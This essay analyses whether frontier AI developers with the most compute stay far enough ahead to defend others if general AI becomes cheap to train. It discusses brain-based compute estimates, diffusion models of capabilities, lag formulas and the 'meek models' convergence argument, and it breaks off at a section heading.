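# Whether compute-rich AI developers can keep a defensive edge when general AI is cheap to train

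## The question, and why general AI might be cheap to train

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that could learn and carry out nearly any intellectual work that people do, including work it wasn't prepared for. A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems today, spending billions of dollars a year on hardware. Nobody knows of a learning algorithm efficient enough to let thousands of much smaller groups train a general AI of their own, and nobody may ever find one. If someone did, the big companies would still own far more hardware. The question is whether that hardware would keep them far enough ahead to protect the rest of the world from what a careless or hostile group might do with general AI, such as design a pandemic pathogen. Some writers think it would, or that even a temporary lead would be enough if the leaders used it to prepare. Others expect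 the lead to shrink as computing gets cheaper, or doubt that hardware gives any protection at all.

### Terms

*Compute* is the processing power that goes into an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Developers first use compute for *training*, in which they run a model over large amounts of data and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, until it performs well. They then use compute for *inference*, which means running the finished model. With more inference compute, they can run more copies of the model, run copies faster, or have the model reason for longer on each task.

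*Algorithmic efficiency* is the performance a method gets from a given amount of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate that it has improved by a factor of two to six each year, so the same performance takes between a half and a sixth of the compute it took a year earlier. *Compute efficiency* is performance per dollar of training, so it also counts better and cheaper chips.

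A *frontier developer* is one of the few organisations that spend the most on compute and train the strongest models. According to *The finances of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would spend nearly $40 billion a year. A *small actor* has a budget thousands to millions of times smaller. A group with a thousandth of Anthropic's budget would have about $40 million a year, and one with a millionth would have about $40,000. Small actors will often run a *trailing system*, which matches what the best systems could do some months or one model generation earlier.

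"Staying ahead" can mean several things, and hardware helps with some more than others. A *capability lead* means that the leader's systems perform better on a stated measure at a given time, such as the share of flaws they find in a piece of software. A *time lead* means that others reach the same capability later. A six-month time lead produces a wide capability gap when systems improve quickly, but hardly any gap when progress stalls. A leader can also run more systems, such as a million copies where a small actor runs ten, even if no single copy is more capable than the small actor's. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. Cheap training might eliminate a time lead without changing who controls that hardware.

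### The brain as an existence proof

The main reason to think general AI could be cheap to train is that a person can learn general intellectual work with one brain and a few decades of experience. Steven Byrnes makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He works on the safety of *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that would learn by algorithms resembling those of the human brain. The brain's design has to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and this limits how complicated its learning method can be. Also, little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, though our ancestors needed none of these on the savannah. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and repeats across some 100 million units.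 Neuroscientists do not know how it works, but he thinks somebody could discover the algorithm and run it on a computer.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating the answer. The one he relies on most starts from the brain's signalling. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signal per second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating them all takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary below 10%. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

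The compute that goes into growing up follows by multiplication. Twenty years last about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a person gets through about 6 × 10²³ FLOP between birth and the age of 20. Stopping at 5 gives 1.6 × 10²³, and going on to 30 gives 9.5 × 10²³. For the price, Grok 4 is a convenient yardstick. This model from the company xAI was, by the count of Epoch AI, the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. That works out at $2 per chip-hour and about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. A human lifetime of learning would then cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The answer moves a great deal with the assumed speed of the brain:

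| Assumed speed of the brain | Place in Carlsmith's estimates | FLOP in 20 years | Price at $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | low end of the plausible range | 6 × 10²¹ | $6,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | more likely than not enough | 6 × 10²³ | $600,000 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | high end of the plausible range | 6 × 10²⁵ | $60 million |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | under 10% chance of needing more | 6 × 10²⁹ | $600 billion |

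A small actor could afford to train general AI across most of the plausible FLOP/s range. Near the top, only the best-funded could, and at 10²¹ FLOP/s general AI would not be cheap to train.

### One gaming GPU

Byrnes's estimate is lower than the central figure. In June 2025 he guessed that human-level, human-speed AGI would need something like one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, both to train from scratch and to run. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. His reference point is OpenAI's GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or $20,000 at the Grok 4 run's price per FLOP. Bengio and colleagues put current frontier runs at about $500 million in compute alone, some 25,000 times as much, and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Cottier, Rahman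 and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of final training runs at the frontier had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016.

Byrnes gives the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's signal count but takes the lower number of synapses and allows only 1 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He argues that even this is too high, because a sensible program would run the brain's algorithm directly, without simulating the biology. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He guesses that running the algorithm directly reduces the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits that he gives no justification for the number. He therefore considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a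 very conservative ceiling. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card at the time, runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and he gave 75% odds that one PC with that card could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

Those odds describe the state of the art three years after the method has become widely known, and the first versions could need much more compute. The odds also concern running the system, not training it. On training, Byrnes observes that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work. For language models, he cites a claim by Holden Karnofsky that puts the corresponding ratio at perhaps several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for this difference of about seven orders of magnitude, beyond the thought that different algorithms are different. This seems the weakest part of the argument.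 A system that takes little compute to run will also take little to train only if the new algorithm resembles the brain in this respect rather than language models, the only general-purpose AI systems anyone has built.

### Doubts about the estimate

Operations in a brain may not correspond neatly to operations in a chip. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the brain's signals are highly sparse, whereas an RTX 4090 reaches 10¹⁴ or even 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers. This difference affects how long training would take. Byrnes says that training on a single card might take many months, though he expects researchers to use about ten H100s. A training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would take one card more than seven years at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but under eight months at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Training on one card in "many months" therefore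 requires either the dense-multiplication speed or an algorithm that cuts the compute needed by more than a factor of a thousand.

Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell, another writer on the subject, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory limits. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of information, then raised the ceiling to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A mind near the new ceiling would not fit into the 16 GB he had assumed for the card, but he kept his odds. These corrections change little for the larger question, because renting 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $1.4 million a month, which is too much for a hobbyist but quite affordable for a start-up.

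A deeper doubt is that evolution did some of the training. On this view, the brain at birth already contains much finely tuned machinery, like a learning algorithm that has trained on millions of lifetimes, and the lifetime estimate counts only the last stage. Repeating even one million lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or $600 billion. Byrnes mostly rejects this argument. He accepts that there is some tuning, for example in the brain's wiring plan, but thinks a small team of programmers could find it by trial and error. The record of neuroscience is not encouraging for his view. Carlsmith points out that researchers have had the wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

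Finding the algorithm may take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training of models it released. The rest went into experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. If the search for a brain-like algorithm took similar amounts of compute, a frontier developer would probably find it first. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a weaker and less efficient version of any new method would appear first, and that someone with a much bigger cluster would use it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming GPU could train a superintelligence. Byrnes instead expects the discovery to come from researchers who play with toy models and publish what they find. They disagree about how much of the work is insight and how much is large-scale experimentation, and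 that seems hard to settle in advance.

However, whoever finds the algorithm pays for the search only once. Epoch AI notes that, in general, a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. An expensive search would therefore affect who has general AI first more than how many have it afterwards. Thousands of small actors could train their own only if training is cheap and the method spreads through publication, leaks or independent rediscovery.

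### Training, downloading and copying

A small actor can get a capable system without training one by downloading an *open-weight model*, whose weights the developer has released for anyone to run and modify. It can also copy a stronger model by *distillation*, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems, and note that distillation can spread capabilities even when the teacher's weights are secret.

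Most of today's evidence about how small actors catch up, including the measured lags of open-weight models behind the frontier, comes from downloading and copying. A cheap algorithm would let them train from scratch instead. A developer can slow both downloading and copying by keeping its weights private and watching who uses its models. Copying by distillation also needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot by itself surpass the best system already built. A group with its own efficient algorithm faces neither limit and might even reach general AI first. But training from scratch takes research skill that downloading doesn't, so the lag for such groups could be longer or shorter than current lags.

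Language models are a proxy here too, because how much extra compute improves performance depends on the algorithm. Byrnes points to a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and performance. It found different curves for transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. Byrnes concludes that today's curves are irrelevant to a new kind of learning algorithm. That is probably too strong, since they are the only measurements anyone has comparing large and small amounts of compute. But a brain-like algorithm could gain far less from extra compute than transformers do, or far more.

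## The view that the largest compute owners stay ahead and can defend the rest

An algorithm that makes training cheap for a start-up also makes it cheap for Google, which can run it on thousands of times more hardware. If extra hardware still improves the result, Google ends up with the better system. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) present a simple model of this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They conclude that the biggest spenders on compute will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, and may be able to use their stronger systems to protect everyone else. They were considering training costs that fall steadily from year to year, so a sudden breakthrough is a harder test of their model.

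### The access effect and the performance effect

The idea goes back to Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who studied data rather than compute. They found it only partly correct that AI firms with huge datasets would lose their advantage once algorithms could learn from less data. They wrote a system's performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d, and assumed that more data always helps, but with diminishing returns beyond some point. A more efficient algorithm then has the same effect as giving everyone more data. If it gets twice as much out of each example, performance rises from f(d) to f(2d). Firms with little data can now do things that used to require more, but firms with a lot of data also improve, so whoever had the most data still has the best system, provided that everyone can use the same algorithm.

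Pilz and colleagues applied this reasoning to money spent on training. Their model is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the investment in training compute in dollars. The function f_h turns dollars into operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a turns operations into performance p, meaning something directly measurable such as a model's error on test data, and depends on the algorithm. Chips and algorithms both improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance.

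Image recognition shows the size of both the access effect and the performance effect. Training a system to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that someone who still spent $1,000 in 2021 got the equivalent of $200,000 of training at 2017 efficiency. Pilz and colleagues attribute the improvement to two trends. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the number needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these rates give a 3.6-fold improvement a year, close to the 3.8-fold implied by the fall in training cost.

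### How a capability spreads

The model has three kinds of actors. Large compute investors spend heavily to build the best systems. Secondary actors, such as small AI companies, have moderate budgets and don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes some threshold. At first nobody can afford to train a system that reaches the threshold. As efficiency improves, large compute investors reach it first, then secondary actors, and later compute-limited actors.

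In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a large investor that already has a more dangerous "Capability Y" by the time a secondary actor reaches Capability X. They call the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to many groups the critical period. Governments and developers can use this period to find out what the new systems can do and build defenses.

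Pilz and colleagues simplify their model by assuming that every actor spends the same amount each year, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that nobody uses a system they did not train. They know that all three assumptions are false and discuss what happens without them.

The claim that leaders meet dangers first also depends on dangerous capabilities requiring a lot of compute. Pilz and colleagues think most probably do, but they note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year, and they think similar tools could play a crucial role in making biological weapons. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how techniques such as longer reasoning at run time and storing a model's weights with less precision are moving capabilities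 from large systems into compact ones that run on consumer devices. Pilz and colleagues also warn that leading developers who don't test thoroughly may miss dangerous capabilities in their own models until the public, including people who want to misuse them, already has the model.

### Defense with stronger systems

If the leader does notice in time, it could use its better system to find and fix security flaws in widely used software before weaker systems find them. It could also detect attacks as they happen, or spot disinformation campaigns. These defenses depend on the leader's system being more capable, which may stop being true when a field approaches a *performance ceiling*, where further training hardly improves results. Pilz and colleagues think the leader would still have an advantage then because it can run more copies of its system, or run them faster.

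A compute advantage probably matters more for large-scale jobs than for small ones. Heim and Huang argue in *DeepSeek*, an essay on the Chinese AI company, that a shortage of compute seriously hinders large-scale uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, but matters less when a single user runs a model for one purpose. Defending a country's software is a large-scale job, so the extra compute would help. But an attacker looking for one way into one hospital is close to a single user, and the leader's extra compute doesn't make that attack much harder to attempt.

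Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, relies far more heavily on defenders' ability to run models with more compute. In July 2024, TIME reported his argument that open-weight models are safe because governments and large institutions could use their greater compute to keep bad actors in check. He repeated the argument in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, saying that defenders will have more compute to get more intelligence from the same models, and in some cases will have better models too. Meta has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it releases open-weight models. The argument is also riskier than that of Pilz and colleagues, who want developers to be cautious about releasing weights because a release gives everyone the model immediately and can't be undone. If attackers and defenders run the same model, the defenders' only remaining advantage is the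 amount of compute they can use to run it.

Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that an attacker needs to get lucky only once, while a defender has to be lucky every time. He added that a virus can kill within days but a treatment can take years to deploy. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay partly answers this. He wants tighter limits on the physical production of harmful materials and quicker approval of new treatments, and he points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. That last point is weaker if most people lacked the skill, since a general AI would supply it.

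Pilz and colleagues make an exception for biotechnology, which they say may favor the attacker so greatly that even a superior system might not help. A very capable protein model, for instance, may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. How offense and defense scale varies widely by field, and where the attacker has a large advantage, they think governments may have to stop the capability from spreading at all. They also suggest controls on the physical steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment, and neither approach requires a lead in AI.

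Even where a stronger system could help with defense, someone has to deploy it. Developers may have no commercial reason to build defenses, so governments may need to pay for them. A system that protects computer networks may need access to sensitive machines and permission to act without human approval, and one that protects people from manipulation may need to read their private messages. Developers may also be unable to reliably control their most advanced systems. In that case, Pilz and colleagues doubt that the leaders could use them for defense, while the ability to build such systems would keep spreading to others.

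### What widens the lead and what narrows it

The leaders' spending has risen over time. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Smaller groups couldn't raise their budgets as fast, so the gap grew. The leaders might not keep spending once a cheap algorithm arrived. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains that this depends on how easily AI can replace other goods and services. Cheaper AI attracts a larger share of the economy's spending if it replaces them easily, but a smaller share if people mostly need it alongside them. Epoch AI considers more spending likelier. A general AI that can do most intellectual work would presumably replace many goods and services, which also points to more spending.

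Leaders can also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, and their teams probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much secret methods matter. They collected the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. They then used a regression to separate the effect of training compute from general progress over time, the developer's own methods, and traits specific to each model. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while general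 progress in methods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Secret methods mattered much more for smaller models. All ten major developers they examined got more out of their compute than small developers did, from 2.3 times as much for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft.

This is fairly good evidence that the largest compute owners stay ahead, at least with current methods. Small actors have less compute and also seem to use it less well. But "methods" here includes better data and the use of stronger models as teachers, so part of Microsoft's advantage could come from copying stronger models rather than from a better algorithm. Efficiency also varied a lot within companies. After Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. A small group could therefore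 do much better than the average small group.

An efficient algorithm may also help large users more than small ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites a comparison in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. And the largest compute owners can adopt methods that others invent. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), techniques for training across many scattered computers let more groups train advanced models, but the companies with the largest data centers can adopt them quickly too. Those companies can also better afford costs such as ultra-fast memory, which often makes up nearly half the price of the most advanced chips.

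Several things can shrink the leaders' advantage. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, so others catch up once the leader has little room to improve, as with systems that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Diminishing returns can have the same effect without a strict ceiling, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that they will make the capabilities of rich and poor developers converge. A leader also loses some of its lead if it slows down to make its systems safe. If it releases a model's weights or lets a spy steal them, it loses its whole lead on that model, because others can use it without paying to train it.

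But ceilings on performance may matter less than they seem to. Tucker and colleagues consider a system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time. Raising this to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it increases the average number of tasks the system completes before its first mistake from 99 to 999. That is about a tenfold improvement when one mistake ruins the whole job, as it might for a system guarding a network.

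### How long small actors lag behind

Pilz and colleagues do not calculate how long the critical period lasts, but a formula follows from their assumptions. Suppose that compute efficiency improves g-fold each year and that a small actor has r times less money than the leader. When the leader can just afford to train a system with some capability, the small actor can pay for only 1/r of that training. It has to wait until efficiency has improved r-fold. After L years efficiency has improved by a factor of g multiplied by itself L times, so gᴸ = r, and the lag is

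L = ln r / ln g

With 100,000 times less money and a tenfold improvement each year, the small actor lags by 5 years.

A tenfold improvement each year is faster than the usual estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports one based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year. If the price performance of chips also doubles every two years, compute efficiency improves about 3.8-fold a year, and the confidence interval becomes 2.5 to 9. The lags in years are then roughly as follows:

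| How many times less money the small actor has | Efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year | 4-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

A leader's head start grows much more slowly than its budget. A leader with a million times a small actor's budget is only twice as far ahead in time as one with a thousand times that budget. Faster progress also shortens the head start, so defenders would have less time to prepare when new capabilities were arriving most quickly.

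If the leader's spending rises 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found, while the small actor's stays the same and efficiency improves 4-fold a year, the small actor's lag behind the leader on the newest capabilities grows by ln 2.4 / ln 4, or about 0.63 years, each year. This formula covers only groups that train their own systems, not those that download or steal one.

### A sudden jump in efficiency

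The formula wrongly treats progress as smooth. In the 2025 AAAI version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues say that algorithms usually improve through separate innovations rather than by doubling in efficiency every nine months. The average rate is a good enough guide when each innovation is small, but a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes imagines might be a single innovation worth many years of ordinary progress.

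If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training with existing methods, a leader with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has half the compute it needs. A small actor might have 10²² FLOP, which costs about $10,000 at the price of the Grok 4 run. At a 4-fold improvement each year, the leader gets the capability after six months and the small actor after about six and a half years. But if someone publishes an algorithm that is 10,000 times as efficient, the capability needs only 10²² FLOP, and both can train it immediately. The six-year lag disappears, although the leader still has 5,000 times as much compute. A hobbyist with 10²¹ FLOP would be less than two years behind.

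No single algorithm is known to have produced a jump close to this size. The gain of transformers over LSTMs was far smaller, at 26-fold. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute behind the smallest model to reach a fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of nearly 8,000 in little more than two years when they included small developers. Among major developers, it fell 50-fold. But this decline came from many changes at many developers, and it may include help from larger models. A new algorithm could also gain more at large scale, as transformers did. If it were 10,000 times as efficient for the leader but only 1,000 times for the small actor, the small actor would still be more than a year and a half behind.

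The outcome also depends on who discovers the algorithm first. If the leader does, it has a time lead for as long as it keeps the method secret. If the small actor does, its 10²² FLOP achieve what would otherwise take 10²⁶, and it overtakes the leader until the leader learns the method. Zuckerberg concedes a similar possibility in *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that a self-improving AI system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electric power, and that with a fraction of the world's compute it might then outmatch everyone else combined. His case for safety through greater compute therefore depends on efficient algorithms spreading quickly to the defenders.

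If everyone gets the algorithm at the same time, the leader has no head start, but it may still have a more capable system. It can train with 5,000 times more compute than the small actor, which will make its system stronger if performance keeps rising past the threshold. Current language models give a rough idea of how much stronger, though a brain-like algorithm may scale differently. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more compute added 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At that rate, 5,000 times more compute multiplies the odds by about 19. If the small actor's system succeeds at 90% of tasks, the leader's would succeed at 99.4%, averaging about 167 successes before a failure instead of 9.

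If AI improves gradually, the leader has years to find and repair flaws before a small actor's system can exploit them. If it improves in a sudden jump, the leader would have to defend others with its stronger system from the first day. The leader may be much better at finding flaws, but the software everyone uses would still contain them, and the small actor could start looking for them at the same time.

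## The view that the lead shrinks as everyone's compute grows

How much better the leader's system is than a small actor's depends on how quickly the benefit of extra compute diminishes. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that it diminishes so steeply that even a company whose spending grows exponentially will end up with little advantage over a developer on a small, fixed budget. They call the systems such a developer can afford "meek models". In July 2026 the same three researchers and two colleagues published a revision that narrows the claim considerably. They now argue that the lead disappears on some measures of performance but lasts forever on others.

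### A fixed budget against a growing one

Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000 to train a model. One never raises its budget, while the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year, roughly as fast as spending on the largest training runs grew between 2010 and 2022. Better chips and algorithms help both equally.

Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A lower loss is better. For language models, loss falls with training compute C along a predictable curve:

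loss = A · C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. The paper uses 1,070 for A, 0.155 for α and 1.7 for L₀, based on a 2022 scaling law known as Chinchilla. After t years, the gap between the two developers' losses is

gap = A · [(g_alg · g_h)^t · C₀]^(−α) − A · [(g_alg · g_h · g_i)^t · C₀]^(−α)

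C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each g is a yearly growth factor: g_h = 1.4 for operations per dollar, g_alg = 2.8 for better algorithms and g_i = 3.57 for spending. Only the second term contains g_i, because only one developer raises its budget. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute, meaning its raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and chips, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, while the other's grows 14-fold. The floor L₀ is the same for both and cancels out. With these values the formula gives:

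| Years | Growing budget as a multiple of the fixed one | Loss above the floor, fixed budget | Loss above the floor, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap widens at first because both developers have a lot of loss left to remove and one of them removes it faster. Later, the richer developer is so close to the floor that it can hardly improve, while the poorer one is still coming down. The widest point comes at

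t = ln[ln(g_h · g_alg · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_alg)] / (α · ln g_i)

or 3.3 years. C₀ does not appear in this formula, so the peak comes equally long after any budget stops being enough for the best model in the world. A budget of $1,000 was enough in 2017, which puts the peak around 2020. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid 2020s. An older scaling law, with an exponent of only 0.057, delays the peak to about ten years. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a plain-language brief on the paper, adds that the developers with the largest budgets may already have had their biggest advantage.

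The far end of the table is unrealistic, because by year 20 the richer developer would be spending about $110 trillion on a model, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. But this hardly affects the conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues also let spending growth slow or stop after five years, and the loss gap changed little because the richer developer was already gaining so little from extra spending.

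The poorer developer falls further behind in time even as the loss gap shrinks. After ten years it has the effective compute that its rival had after five, and after twenty years it has what its rival had after ten. Its lag keeps growing, as it did in the model of Pilz and colleagues. The richer developer's lead in capability, measured by loss, still shrinks because the extra years bring little improvement.

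An efficient new algorithm would speed up the convergence. If it made everyone's compute go 10,000 times further and kept the same exponent, it would cut both losses above the floor, and the gap between them, to about a quarter. On this measure, the algorithm would immediately weaken the leader's position, even if the leader adopted it on the first day.

### Checks against real models

The authors also looked for the same pattern in measures closer to practical use than loss. They fitted an S-shaped curve that relates loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The gap in exam scores also starts small, grows and then closes. When a task requires several correct answers in a row, the richer developer's advantage lasts longer.

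They also asked how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% risk of being wrong, which of two models predicts it better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the widest gap in the table and about 220 tokens after twenty years. The models become harder to tell apart, but 220 tokens is still only a long paragraph.

The evidence from commercial models is mixed. Using Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best overall MMLU-Pro score with the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use. The cheap models caught up quickly. That fits a second version of their theoretical model, in which a user has a fixed budget for running AI models and can afford one that is effectively nine times larger each year. But a user can run a cheap model without being able to train one. Their closest substitute for a fixed training budget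 was a fixed model size, and at a fixed size the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They had predicted that the gap would peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion weights, so a growing gap in 2025 fits the theory. However, the largest gap in MMLU-Pro scores came in 2023 and 2024, which does not fit. They call these data inconclusive, and the claim about training rests mainly on the formula.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

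Loss has a floor and exam scores have a ceiling of 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the revision of the argument, shows how much the argument depends on such limits. It considers any performance measure P(C) that changes smoothly with effective training compute C and never falls as compute rises. Two developers start with the same compute, C₀. One developer's compute grows by a factor of b each year and the other's by a smaller factor a, with both factors above 1. The paper calls the measure "meek" if the gap P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) shrinks to zero over time for every such choice of a, b and C₀, and "mighty" otherwise.

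On any bounded measure of performance, the gap between a richer and a poorer developer eventually shrinks towards zero. Shared progress keeps raising even the poorer developer's effective compute, so both developers' scores climb towards the same limit.

An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. When compute grows exponentially, log C rises in a straight line, and the richer developer's line is steeper, so the gap on a measure that follows log C keeps widening. The gap in log log C depends on the ratio between the two lines, which settles at a constant. With the growth rates of 14 and 3.9 from the 2025 paper, this gap settles at about 0.66. On measures that grow more slowly than log log C, the gap shrinks toward zero. The proof also requires that the measure's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls,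 which excludes measures that keep alternating between fast and slow growth.

If C is compute in FLOP, log log C grows very slowly but has no upper limit. It rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute increases a million-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If a measure has no ceiling and improves noticeably with each increase in compute, the gap will almost certainly last.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same measures converge if compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, but they assume that the leader keeps pulling away. If the leader instead kept 5,000 times as much compute as a small actor, its lead would stay constant on a measure that follows log C and vanish on one that follows log log C. A fixed ratio may be closer to what would happen once a cheap algorithm had spread, if the leaders saw no reason to keep raising their spending.

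The same ability can often be measured on both a bounded and an unbounded scale. The percentage of correct answers can't exceed 100, but the number of nines in that percentage can grow without limit. Tucker and colleagues considered the step from 99% to 99.9%, which a system could follow with a step to 99.99%, and so on. Each step adds one nine but fewer percentage points than the step before.

In games, win rate is bounded but playing strength is not. In the Bradley–Terry model, strength is like a number of lottery tickets, and a player's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets in the match. A player with 99 tickets beats a player with one ticket 99% of the time. With 999 tickets it wins 99.9% of the time, so a tenfold increase in strength adds less than one percentage point. Experiments with board games suggest that strength keeps growing as a power of training compute. But any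 cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a stronger program.

For work in general, success on a fixed task has an upper limit, but the length of task a system can complete does not. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. The first engineer will gradually stop noticing the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, but the second will always notice it.

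Which measure is better depends on what people need the system for. Some harms require only a fixed level of capability, so the bounded measure seems right for them. But a defender who has to keep intruders out of millions of computers benefits from every additional nine of reliability, so the other measure seems right there.

### Success rates and time horizons

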